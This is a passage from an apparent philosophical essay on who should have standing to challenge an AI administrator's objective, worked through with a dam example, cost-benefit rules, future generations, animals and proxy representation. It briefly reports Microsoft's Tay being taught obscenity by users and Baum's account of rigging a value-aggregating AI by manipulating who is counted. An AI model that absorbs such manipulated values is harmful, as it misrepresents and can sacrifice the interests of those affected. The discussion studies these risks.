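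Some defenders of the principle have therefore put less emphasis on votes. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, thinks people should be able to influence any organisation whose actions "regularly or deeply" affect their interests, including administrative agencies, companies and foreign governments. They may do so directly, through a delegate, or passively through the way an institution is set up. Fung and Gray mention rules that require decision-makers to review the effects of their actions. Fung would also keep adjusting who is included as the effects change, which suits an AI administrator that may work on ports one year and hospitals the next.

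Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that Goodin's conclusion becomes absurd only if any effect on a person entitles them to a vote. People can also have influence through legal standing, protest, public argument, advocacy groups and the ability to leave. Warren also requires a claim to rest on an essential interest in developing one's abilities or governing one's life, and the claim is stronger the more the decision affects that interest. Interests in food, shelter, education and security meet this requirement, but an interest in getting a ticket for a new film does not.

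Warren uses the threshold to answer an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice affects all of them, but letting them vote on it would take away her control over her own life. A farmer who loses her harvest would meet Warren's threshold, but a shopper abroad who pays slightly more for rice would not. However, a large loss can go unchallenged if enough people share it. If the farmers' loss of 60 fell evenly on six million shoppers, perhaps nobody would qualify to challenge the administrator over it.

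Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for voting but accepts something very close to standing. If an organisation's decision significantly affects someone's life, he thinks that person has at least a presumptive right to be heard. Depending on the setting, that could mean a right to be consulted, to complain, to sue or even to demand that the organisation reconsider. He would therefore give the farmers most of what Warren would, but not a vote.

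### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank, which lends to governments for projects such as roads and dams, has had a procedure of this kind since 1994. Its three-member Inspection Panel investigates complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. According to the Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*, any two or more people in the country where the project is may file one. They must believe that the Bank's failure to follow its own policies has harmed, or is likely to harm, their rights or interests "in a direct and material way". The rule does not mention citizenship. A local representative may act for them, but a foreign one may do so only in exceptional cases.

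By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, 52 of them from Africa, about projects in 56 countries, according to The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026). That is fewer than six a year, and many don't lead to a full investigation. Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* counted 128 requests by that anniversary, when the Panel was on its 36th investigation. The small number of complaints doesn't prove that the projects did little harm, because people may not know about the Panel or may be afraid to use it. A complaint about cyclone recovery in Mozambique, which the Panel registered in December 2025, alleged that local representatives had threatened people to make them withdraw or keep quiet (World Bank Inspection Panel's *Cyclone Idai Kenneth Emergency Recovery and Resilience Project*).

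The Panel does not require complainants to be citizens, but its rule about location would still prevent the farmers downstream of the dam from filing in the ordinary way. If the Bank financed the dam, the project would be in the country upstream, and the farmers live across the border. One of the Bank's executive directors can request an inspection in special cases, but the directors represent member governments, so the farmers would again have to rely on diplomacy.

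It also examines only whether the Bank followed its own policies. A villager can complain that staff skipped a required environmental study, but she can't use the procedure to argue that the Bank should lend for clinics instead of dams. In the Mozambican case, the Bank's management defended itself partly by saying it had reviewed some of the complaints in accordance with Bank policy. The limit is less severe when the policies promise protection. If an AI administrator's published rules said that it would count foreign losses in full, a similar panel could catch it giving the farmers' losses a tenth of that weight, but the panel would find no violation if the rules gave those losses no weight at all.

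The executive directors keep control over the procedure as well. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *2025 IPN Operating Procedures* (2025) lets them review how the Panel applies its mandate. An operator that copied this arrangement for an AI administrator would let its own board decide how far outsiders could question the administrator.

### People not yet born

A complaints procedure of this sort serves people who are present to complain. Goodin calls future people "ontologically disenfranchised", because people cannot vote before they exist. He answers that the principle covers affected interests, and that one person can look after another's interests, as guardians do for orphans. But he thinks guardianship works best between people who are close, and he calculates how quickly closeness fades. If a generation lasts 30 years and everyone has two children, a person will have 1,024 descendants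 in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin mistakenly prints 256.) Each of those descendants will also have 1,024 ancestors in that person's generation, so the person has little reason to feel specially responsible for any of them.

The dam fails after about three generations, when each person alive today would have eight great-grandchildren on the same assumptions. Family feeling might do some good over that time, but Goodin would rely on public duties to the future, with an officer who can complain when the state breaches them. He thinks democracy requires this, so a majority that ignores future interests is acting undemocratically. Lagerspetz disagrees, because people who don't exist can't authorise anyone to represent them. He thinks a spokesperson for them might improve decisions, but would not be there because they have a right to take part.

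Both positions leave open whether the dam affects future people at all, and the non-identity problem is a reason to doubt that it does. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive. A dam moves villages, jobs and roads, so over time more and more of the people born will be different from those who would have been born without it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed the problem at length in 1984, thought that after three centuries a community would contain no one who would have been born under both of two rival policies.

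Suppose Maya is born beside the reservoir 60 years after the dam is built, and loses her house when the dam starts to fail. If the state had never built the dam, she would not have existed. So as long as her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the dam left her worse off. If the same is true of everyone below the dam, the loss of 1,000 is the difference between how well they live and how well a different set of people would have lived in their place, and it is not a loss to anyone in the ordinary sense.

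The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö uses this problem to defend the all-affected principle. If political decisions affected future people, the principle would require them to take part, which is impossible. He does not think it would be enough to include only those who can take part, because that could bias the result in their favour. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, he concludes that major political decisions do not affect people several generations away. Almost everyone alive that far ahead will owe their existence to the decision we make. The people who would have existed under a different decision never will, so nothing happens to them.

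Tännsjö also doubts that anyone could represent future people. Suppose one policy leads to ten billion very happy people and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Representatives of whichever group will exist have no complaint about the policy that creates it. If both possible groups have representatives, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion. Weighting votes by stake reverses that result, but not if the larger group is large enough. If a very happy life is worth 80 points and a life barely worth living is worth 1, the happy group wins by 800 billion points to 11 billion, but it would lose to a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, though he knows that many people don't.

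He would therefore stop trying to represent future people and ask present voters to look for the morally right decision. He thinks a policy can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. A citizen could still argue that a 3% discount rate is immoral, but she would be making her own moral case rather than pressing a claim on anyone's behalf.

One reply is to measure harm against a decent minimum instead of against what would otherwise have happened. Tännsjö mentions the view that we harm a person if we cause her to exist below a certain level, although he thinks this stretches the ordinary meaning of "harm". The view fits well with Warren's threshold of essential interests. If the failing dam leaves Maya without a safe home, she has a claim even though she owes her existence to the dam. But this view gives no claim to people whose lives are fairly good, even if different people could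 have had excellent lives instead.

Goodin's focus on interests suggests another reply. Whoever lives below the dam will want it to hold, even though nobody can yet say who they will be. Tännsjö answers a similar objection about nuclear waste by saying that people with worthwhile lives must be glad we disposed of the waste badly, because otherwise they would not be alive. That doesn't seem to answer the objection, because Maya can be glad to exist and still have an interest in the dam holding. It is less clear that this interest gives her a complaint against the decision to build it.

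Maya has a much simpler complaint if the administrator is still running. Suppose that in the dam's 99th year, when she is 39, the system postpones repairs because its objective gives too little weight to later damage. She already exists, and repairs would have left her better off, so the non-identity problem does not arise. She can therefore object to an objective still in use, even if she has no complaint about a one-off decision made before she was born. This strengthens the case for letting people challenge the objective for as long as it is in use, but it is weaker support for the view that someone should challenge it for her today.

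### Animals

The word "interests" doesn't restrict the principle to humans. Lagerspetz restricts his version to "competent adults", partly to set aside controversies about children, animals and future generations. Tännsjö adds in a footnote that a system representing possible people in proportion to their stakes would also have to find a way to represent sentient animals. Warren's threshold is harder to apply to animals, because a trout needs food and safety but doesn't govern itself together with others.

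The non-identity problem also arises sooner for animals than for people. The dam changes when and where fish spawn, and within a few years most fish in the river may be individuals that would not have hatched without it. The fish alive when construction begins therefore have a clearer claim than those that hatch later.

Proportional influence would be the hardest part to apply, because there is no agreed unit for what the fish lose. Suppose a million fish live in the river, and each loses a hundred-thousandth of a unit. At a 3% discount rate, their combined loss of 10 units gives them about 5% of the vote, and the three human groups hold the rest. If a biologist put the loss per fish a hundred times higher, the fish would hold about 83%, and whoever voted for them could stop the dam alone.

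## Count every interest in the objective instead of granting standing

If each group gets votes in proportion to its stake and votes for its own interests, the vote on the dam gives the same answer as adding up the gains and losses. A government could therefore skip the vote and include the interests of the farmers, future people and the fish in the objective, each at its proper weight. The administrator would add up the gains and losses, and nobody would have standing to challenge the result.

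### The case for counting alone

If the objective already gives everyone the right weight, even a failed challenge does harm, because people have to wait for whatever the administrator was about to build. A successful challenge does more harm, because it replaces a correct objective with an incorrect one.

Even good reviewers could make things worse. Suppose 1,000 challenges reach a panel that judges nine in ten correctly. If the objective is at fault in 1% of cases, the panel corrects 9 of the 10 real errors but introduces 99 by upholding bad challenges. If the objective is at fault in 20% of cases, the panel corrects 180 errors and introduces 80. Assuming all errors matter equally, the panel does more good than harm only if the objective is at fault in more than 10% of cases.

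The people who bring challenges are also an unrepresentative sample of those affected. A construction company can pay lawyers for years, and the British charity that fought the visa-streaming tool had donors and public support. Fish have no such resources, but if the objective includes them, they count in every decision about the river, whether or not any human takes up their cause. The farmers also gain, because the sum includes their full loss of 60, whereas they would lose an ordinary vote whenever the citizens voted together.

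All of this assumes that somebody knows the right weights and has put them into the objective.

### Three choices that come before any consultation

A designer who distrusts her own judgement might tell the system to find the weights by studying what society values. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that she would still have to decide for herself whose values to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them into one view that the system can act on. Baum calls the first decision "standing", although he means something closer to being counted than to having a right to bring a challenge.

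She can't leave these choices to the system, because it cannot consult anyone until it has a list of people to ask, a way of asking them and a rule for adding up the answers. Democracies face the same difficulty, known as the boundary problem. Baum points out that American women first won the vote when men voted to give it to them.

How preferences are measured can change the result as much as which people are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6% to infinity. Some of that spread comes from what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how they measured people's preferences. The dam's loss of 1,000 in 100 years would count as about 487,000 today at a rate of −6%, and as nothing at an infinite rate.

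One person's values can also look different depending on how the designer measures them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, whereas one that followed her view of how she ought to drive would save energy. Either method could arguably capture her real values, so the designer has to choose. Fish can't answer questions, and future people have no behaviour to observe, so the designer must appoint someone to answer for them.

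Combining the answers causes trouble even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose three equally populous regions rank a dam, a hospital and a tax cut:

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Dam | Hospital | Tax cut |
| East | Hospital | Tax cut | Dam |
| South | Tax cut | Dam | Hospital |

Two of three regions prefer the dam to the hospital, two prefer the hospital to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the dam, so the majority preferences form a circle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The system could break the circle by measuring how strongly each region feels, but then it has to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Some people will also hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks that nobody may ever flood a sacred valley and another thinks that nobody may ever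 deny a town water, the system would have to give infinite weight to both sides.

Baum concludes that it may matter less than it seems whether an AI follows society's values or a moral theory its designers picked. An administrator that promotes everyone's welfare and one that follows everyone's values will make similar decisions about the dam if both include future people or both leave them out. So a government that wants to count every interest must first decide whose interests to include.

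### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the most ambitious attempt to keep designers' opinions out of an AI's goals. He proposed it for a superintelligence that might take over the world, not for a ministry's planning software. The superintelligence would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

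The procedure has roughly four steps. First, the AI builds a detailed model of each person's mind. Second, it changes the models, but not the people, to show what each person would want with more knowledge and more time to reflect. Third, it looks for wishes that the improved models share. Fourth, it acts on those wishes. In the dam case, the AI would use the discount rate that citizens would settle on after learning about silt in detail, rather than the one they use when they are tired and busy.

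This appeals to anyone who wants to count interests correctly, since it is meant to correct people's mistakes as well as add up their wishes. But Baum doubts that long reflection always improves people's values. He mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully from the harm of being born to the conclusion that having children is wrong. If everyone acted on that conclusion, humanity would die out. A designer would also have to choose whether the models reflect alone or in discussion, how long they go on, and what happens to contradictions that remain.

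Yudkowsky's version extrapolates only the wishes of existing humans. The system would give animals and future people as much weight as those humans would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thought this might well be enough, because if people ought to care about animals, their wiser selves would.

### Moret's version for all sentient beings

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that nobody would accept this reasoning if it excluded humans. Most people would reject a system that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Wiser men might give women's interests equal weight, but women would suffer if they didn't. Moret thinks animals run a greater risk, since humans tend to care most about those who resemble them and already cause enormous suffering on factory farms for the taste of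 meat.

He proposes to extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any future digital minds that can feel. He would also include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because uncertainty about whether it is sentient wouldn't justify risking harm to it. A squirrel can't think about its values, but he notes that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. In both cases the AI would have to model a more capable version of the mind.

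Baum gives the more everyday example of robots that manage livestock, which some farms already use. If these robots learn their values from the farm's managers, they may treat the animals more callously than human farmhands do. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to spare them pain without reducing production much, or might conclude that they should set them free.

Under Moret's scheme, the AI would serve the beings alive at each moment, so future people would count directly, but only once they exist. He rejects the simpler rule of serving everyone who will exist after the AI has acted, because the AI could then create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and neglect everyone else.

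This safeguard weakens the protection of future people. When the state approves the dam, the system gives no direct weight to Maya, who is born beside the reservoir 60 years later. It would consider her only because the beings alive at the time cared about her, or because their wiser selves foresaw that she would join them. It would count her fully when deciding on repairs in the 99th year. So when a decision can't be reversed, Moret's proposal gives future people much the same indirect protection that he thinks is too weak for animals.

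The other difficulty is that some animals vastly outnumber humans. Critics have pointed out that Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every human. If each ant counted as much as a person, human wishes would barely affect the objective. Under the philosopher Jeff Sebo's approach, a creature's weight would be the probability that it is sentient multiplied by the strength of its interests if it is. Suppose an ant has a 10% chance of being sentient and its interests would be a hundred-thousandth as strong as a human's. Ants would still outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1. If their interests were a millionth as strong, humanity would outweigh the ants by 4 to 1. Nobody can measure the strength of an ant's interests precisely enough to tell these two figures apart.

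Critics have also imagined a huge alien civilisation whose members each mildly dislike the existence of humans. If the AI added up everyone's wishes, the aliens' many small dislikes might outweigh the humans' strong wish to live. Extrapolation might remove the dislike, but nobody can be sure it would. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's version, since a large human majority could mildly dislike a minority. A system can count people's interests in full and still sacrifice them, and people without standing to challenge its objective would have no way to stop it.

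A blunter objection is that humans should include all other humans because they need one another's cooperation, but ants have nothing to offer or threaten. Moret replies that Yudkowsky would include young children and people who have never heard of AI, who also have no bargaining power. Another objection is that most voters would reject a system that counted animals equally. Moret answers that, under the all-affected principle, a vote among humans alone is not a fair test because the AI would also affect animals.

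However, he does not claim that anyone should build it. A mistake in a system designed to care about digital minds could be worse than a mistake in a system that ignores them, for instance if the system created a great many of these minds and failed to notice that they were suffering. Trying to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

### Who counts in cost-benefit analysis

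Governments have made a simpler version of this choice for decades. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials put a money value on a policy's good and bad effects and compare the totals, much as the imaginary administrator does with the dam. Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were adding up. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, foetuses and criminals. A thief gains from a burglary, but few people would want the police to subtract his lost income from the benefits of catching him.

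They distinguished four ways to grant standing. A person can take part in the decision, as citizens do. Analysts can count a person's preferences, as they could with the farmers. They can count the welfare of a being that can't express preferences, such as a fish. Or an absent party can have a representative it did not choose, as is usually suggested for future people. So even in 1986, their idea of standing covered both being counted and having a say. People who think counting is enough accept the second and third ways and consider the others unnecessary.

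Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, hoped to resolve particular cases by returning to the method's underlying value assumptions. But Whittington and MacRae thought that some cases would remain unresolved, and that experts might need to bring more people into their group or work with politicians. They seem to have been right about foreigners, at least in the United States, where policy on counting their interests has changed with the president.

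Since 2003, a White House document called Circular A-4 has guided how American agencies analyse regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. The Obama administration nevertheless counted damage worldwide when it estimated the harm from climate change. Under the same circular, the first Trump administration's estimate was about a tenth as large, mainly because it counted only damage inside the United States (Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022)).

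The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. The old discount rates were 7% for investment and 3% for consumption, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, an advocacy group's account that strongly favours the revision. The new default was 2%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the draft had proposed 1.7%, and that the final version kept advice on taking a global point of view and on distributional weights, which count a dollar for more if it goes to a poorer person. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* explains that the guidance set out when agencies could consider global effects, so they did not always have to.

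We can run the dam through both versions, using each rate for the whole century and assuming that the future people are Americans:

| Guidance | Discount rate | Farmers across the border | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | left out | +99 | build |
| 2003 | 3% | left out | +48 | build |
| 2023 | 2% | left out | −38 | do not build |
| 2023 | 2% | included | −98 | do not build |

The new discount rate is enough to stop the dam, whether or not the agency counts the farmers. Distributional weights could also stop it, even if the agency didn't count future people. If the farmers were poor and the agency counted their losses double, the loss of 60 would become 120, which is more than the citizens' gain.

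The revision lasted about 14 months. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which told the White House budget director to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 one. Cordes (2026) thinks the older circular is still useful, although he would have widened the scope of the analysis. The White House still requires agencies to do these analyses. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a proposal by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center to exempt tax and benefit rules because the method gives little useful guidance on them.

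In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of emissions rules while it considered other techniques, because the old figures suggested more certainty than the evidence allowed. It would still report how much pollution a rule prevented. Newspapers accused it of valuing human life at zero dollars. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) considers this unfair, because the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set pollution rules without weighing costs against monetised benefits. An official can use her judgement to compare tonnes of soot with dollars of cost, but an AI administrator that approves whatever has a positive total would treat the missing figure as zero, as it did with the harm to the fish.

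This record supports part of the case for counting. Agencies can include foreigners and people not yet born without giving them a vote or a lawyer, and counting them makes a difference. But one president's officials included them and another's took them out. A farmer abroad could comment on the 2023 draft but had no right to demand that the government keep the final version. People not yet born could do neither, though a group of Californian children sued over discounting.

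Kysar's *Discounting . . . on Stilts* makes a deeper objection. It argues that cost-benefit analysis is meant to determine how much a society should do for later generations, but the choice of discount rate largely settles that question in advance. Someone who reads only the total would mistake this assumption for a finding.

### Who has helped to write the rules for AI models

AI companies have consulted the public about their models' values, but only on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results and called the approach Collective Constitutional AI. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in various countries and used their answers to revise some of the published rules for its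 models.

These exercises show that members of the public can help write a model's rules. They also illustrate Baum's point about who decides first, since the companies chose whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers. The American sample left out everyone who would use such a chatbot abroad. No survey can include people who don't exist yet, and neither company tried to appoint anyone to answer for them.

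The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values it wants its models to have, lists the welfare of any nonhuman beings that matter morally among the many things the model should weigh. It doesn't give these considerations particular weights. Anthropic asks its models for feedback on the document and wants to know if they disagree with it after reflection, but the company makes the final decision. Outsiders can write to the company, but the constitution sets up no procedure that requires Anthropic to answer proposed amendments. An AI administrator built on such a model could inherit its values.

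### Manipulating who is counted

Whoever controls the list of those who count has a reason to shape it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how someone could rig an AI that follows society's combined values, by tampering with either its design or the society it measures. A designer can include only allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Someone who can't touch the design can change the population instead, by keeping rivals from taking part, forcing them to assimilate or, at the extreme, killing them.

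If the system follows the values of everyone now alive, a massacre changes the values it follows without breaking any of its rules. Baum argues that past violence has already had this effect. Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. If colonisers had not killed so many of them, an average of human values today might put more weight on the river and the people who will inherit the dam.

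More ordinary manipulation would be hard to spot, because a designer can choose a defensible option for a bad reason. With everyone but the fish included at a 3% discount rate, the dam's total is −12. A minister who wants it built can raise the total to +8 without removing the farmers or future people. She can pick 3.5%, the rate that the British Treasury has long used for the first 30 years of a project, and apply it to the whole century. She can then truthfully announce that the administrator counts everyone. Baum compares such a system to the elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate.

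Few systems of this kind exist yet, and most of those are for research, so he is mostly describing a risk rather than something that has already happened. He suggests limiting what they may decide, for example by letting society's values guide the AI only where this would not greatly reduce overall welfare. He also insists on judging whether a manipulation is bad by a standard outside the system's own total, because the manipulation has already changed that total. Programming the AI with a fixed moral theory would protect it against some of these manipulations, but not against a dishonest designer.

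### Whether the system can correct itself

The main objection to counting interests without granting standing is that those left out, or given too little weight, cannot correct the mistake. If the objective leaves out the farmers, they can't make the administrator answer them. The people who could correct the error benefit from it and may not know it exists.

Defenders can reply that an objective need not stay fixed. The system could keep learning, as extrapolated volition is meant to do, and Moret warns against permanently locking in today's values. It might compare its forecasts with what happens and, if a dam reduced the harvest downstream by more than predicted, use a better figure for the next dam. This is a good way to correct errors of fact, and possibly faster than a lawsuit.

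The argument is much less convincing about whose interests count. A system improves by reducing its errors on whatever it scores. If the score covers only citizens, a ruined harvest abroad is not an error, so more data will help the administrator serve citizens without helping it notice harm to foreign farmers. Learning from whoever gets in touch is also risky. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a persistent minority soon taught it to be obscene.

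People who are already included might come to want others included, as men eventually did when they gave women the vote, though women had campaigned for it for decades. Excluded people may also know things about their treatment that nobody else would think to tell the system.

The earlier calculation about the panel treated each challenge as a separate case with its own chance of error, so it looks different if the mistake is in the objective. An objective that leaves out foreigners is wrong about every dam, port and power line that harms them, and one successful challenge could correct all those decisions. A wrongly upheld challenge would do damage on the same scale, which is a reason to let challengers force a review but not rewrite the weights. The people harmed by such an error are the most likely to find it. The farmers can at least object in writing, but the fish and the people not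 yet born would need somebody to object for them.

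## Trustees should challenge for those who cannot

We can be sure that the people living below the dam in 100 years won't want it to collapse, even if we know little else about them. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, makes the same point about fresh air, clean water and nutritious food, which people will need however different their lives are from ours. Trout will still need cold water with enough oxygen. These interests are real and easy to foresee, so supporters of proxies want someone to have standing to defend them for those who can't file a challenge themselves.

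Beyond such basic needs, guesses become less reliable. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) doubts that we can know whether people in the distant future will want national parks or need renewable fuels. A proxy can therefore object with some confidence to a dam that will become dangerous, but with much less to one that will spoil a view.

### Guardians of children and incapacitated adults

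The law already provides for people who have interests but can't defend them. If a child inherits a house, or an accident leaves a man unable to manage his money, a court can appoint a guardian to act for them. The guardian knows who the beneficiary is and owes that person loyalty, so she may not sell the child's house cheaply to her own brother. If she does, a relative can complain and the court can remove her.

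The duty of loyalty carries over well to these proxies. A state could bar a proxy for future people from holding shares in the company that builds the dam. Zwarthoed notes that Hungary's ombudsmen for future generations may not hold another job or political office. A court could also remove a proxy who took a bribe, but somebody would have to notice and complain. A child may grow up and sue a bad guardian, but future people will be born too late to sue a bad proxy, and fish will never be able to.

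The known beneficiary is harder to replace. A guardian can visit a child and ask what she wants, but nobody can ask Maya, who will be born beside the reservoir in 60 years. A biologist can examine the fish, but a proxy for the whole river would find it hard to be loyal to a million clients whose interests conflict because some eat others.

Medical decisions raise a similar difficulty. When a patient is unconscious, a close relative may have to work out what he would have agreed to. A daughter can remember that her father hated hospitals. No one has such memories of future people, so their proxy has to reason from what people in their position would probably want.

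### What makes a proxy legitimate

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set the terms for much of the modern debate in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she distinguished several senses of representation. In the formal sense, a representative needs authorization (a process, such as an election, that gives her the position) and accountability (the people she represents can punish her or make her respond to them). The unborn can neither authorize a proxy nor hold one accountable.

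Pitkin also recognised that a representative can resemble people, symbolise them or act in their interest. A proxy might do well at acting in their interest, but Pitkin thought that acting for people also meant being responsive to them, and a proxy can't respond to people who have expressed no views. A delegate would need instructions from them, so the proxy has to be a trustee, who uses her own judgement about what is best for them.

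Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin takes the represented group as given. He argues that somebody makes a claim to represent a group, and that the claim always contains a picture of that group. Suppose an angling club tells a review panel that a certain biologist speaks for the river's fish, which need deep, cold water. The club makes the claim, and the panel is its audience. The club's description is a selective portrait of the real fish. Another club might describe the same fish as stock for its members to catch.

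Saward thinks an audience can always challenge such a portrait. A voter can reply, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Fish and unborn people can't, so only living people can accept or reject the portrait, and they may accept a false one because it suits them. Saward mainly wants to explain how representation happens, and he doesn't say when people should believe a proxy. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes how theorists who share his approach have looked for other standards, such as whether a representative empowers the people she speaks for.

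Thompson would appoint trustees to protect the democratic process so that later generations can make their own collective decisions. The trustees would not need to predict most of what future citizens will want. Each generation would have to leave the next at least as much control as it has itself or, in a more demanding version, as much as it can without reducing its own. Nobody could hold the trustees to account on behalf of the future, so the requirements of their role would have to constrain them instead.

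These trustees could temporarily stop a measure that seriously damaged future democratic control, but an independent court would review their challenge. They could also make the government publish a statement justifying any such damage. Thompson borrows the idea partly from the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who stood outside ordinary politics and defended the common people. He thinks the power to challenge matters more than the power to overrule.

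A trustee of this kind could challenge the rule that requires a four-fifths majority to change the administrator's 3% discount rate. She could also object if the government adopted an objective that later officials could not read or amend. But the dam's collapse would destroy homes and fields, and unless it also damaged people's ability to govern themselves, the loss of 1,000 would fall outside her job. She is the easiest kind of proxy to justify because she claims to know so little, but Maya needs someone who can talk about the dam.

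### Whom future people would accept

Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose a hypothetical acceptance test for proxies who take on such questions. It requires a representative to be willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way we can reasonably expect those people would approve of if they could.

Anyone could claim to pass, so Byskov and Hyams derive two conditions that are easier to check. The representative must have reasonable experience of the kind of harm future people will face and be motivated to represent them fairly. They think the same people will usually meet both conditions, because shared experience tends to produce empathy, which makes people want to help. They would choose people whom climate change has already hurt over people who only profess concern, which is easy to fake.

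We can apply the test to three candidates in the dam example, taking the first condition to mean experience of living with a dangerous dam or a damaged river.

By this test, a scientist who studies silt should advise the proxy rather than serve as one, unless she has lived through something like losing her home to a flood. She may know better than anyone when the dam will become unsafe, but Byskov and Hyams point out that a representative can hire scientific advisers and can't easily acquire that experience. The scientist's motives are also uncertain, especially if the ministry pays for her research.

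A youth organization's members will live with the dam for longer than the ministers who approve it will. But a member who is 20 today will have its water and electricity for most of her life and will almost certainly be dead when it fails. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, finds the claims that young climate activists make for future generations quite legitimate, but sees no guarantee that children and young people think further ahead than adults. Their presence may still help by making others think about those who come later. The organization is a poor proxy for the experience of people a century away, and only a somewhat better one for their motivation.

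The foreign farmers downstream have the most relevant experience, because the dam would damage their own lives. They are also less foreign to the people of the next century than they seem. Thompson argues that national boundaries matter less the further ahead we look, because nobody can say where each country's descendants will live. But the farmers' interests could diverge from those of future people as soon as negotiations began. If the farmers accepted compensation and dropped the challenge, the people living below the dam in 100 years would still face the loss of 1,000.

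Byskov and Hyams consider a similar worry, that people already suffering from climate change would prefer quick relief to lasting solutions. They reply that the two often coincide, since reducing inequality today also helps people cope later, and that empathy would guide the choice. In the dam case the two do not coincide, so the reply depends on empathy. The evidence for this part of the test is rather thin. Two of the studies they cite concern empathy with a rape victim, and Setälä notes that future people, who have no identities yet, can appear only in abstract terms that seldom arouse empathy.

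They also accept that forcing a country to appoint foreigners would be politically difficult, and propose that each country choose from its own worst-affected people. That suggests that citizens who already live below an older, failing dam, advised by the scientist, would be a better choice than any of the three candidates. These citizens know what the danger is like and have no claim of their own against the new dam that the government could pay them to drop.

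The test also has a logical weakness. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons for giving it. If future people would accept a proxy because she treats their interests fairly, we could ask directly whether she does. Byskov and Hyams leave this open, since their two conditions could test for either acceptance or fairness. For the fish, only the fairness test works, because trout can't approve of a proxy.

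### Misjudging interests and neglecting them

Setälä separates two failures that people often treat as one. A government can misjudge what an absent group needs because its forecasts are poor or it is biased. It can also neglect the group, either by never raising the issue or looking into the consequences, or by going ahead despite understanding the harm. The two failures overlap, since an official who doesn't care about the future is unlikely to pay for a good forecast of it.

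Better information mainly corrects misjudgment. Suppose new surveys of the river raise the estimated future loss from 1,000 to 1,500. With citizens and future people counted at 3%, the total falls from +48 to +22, so the dam still goes ahead. The estimated loss would have to reach about 1,920 to stop it. If a proxy instead persuaded the operators to use 2%, the original estimate of 1,000 would be enough to stop the dam. The 3% rate may be an honest mistake about how to weigh the future, or a minister may have chosen it to get the dam approved. More data about silt won't correct the rate in either case.

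A remedy for neglect can be just as incomplete. A devoted proxy with the power to suspend the dam might be wrong about the river. If she gets the dam cancelled when its reservoir would have lasted 300 years and carried several generations through droughts, the people she wanted to protect will go short of water.

Setälä thinks panels of randomly chosen citizens, who hear experts and debate one another, are good at correcting misjudgment, but she is less sure they correct neglect. If protecting the future would require sacrifices from most members, they may give it little weight, and no future person will be there to object.

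Setälä describes an exercise by Hara and colleagues that tries to fill that gap. Half the participants played future people, in costume, and argued with the other half. This changed the group's priorities and brought conflicts between the generations into the open. The exercise gave some participants the job of caring about the future, but they still had to guess what future people would want. Setälä would therefore combine such role-play with expert evidence and a mixed group of citizens who can question the guesses.

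### Nobody can dismiss the proxy

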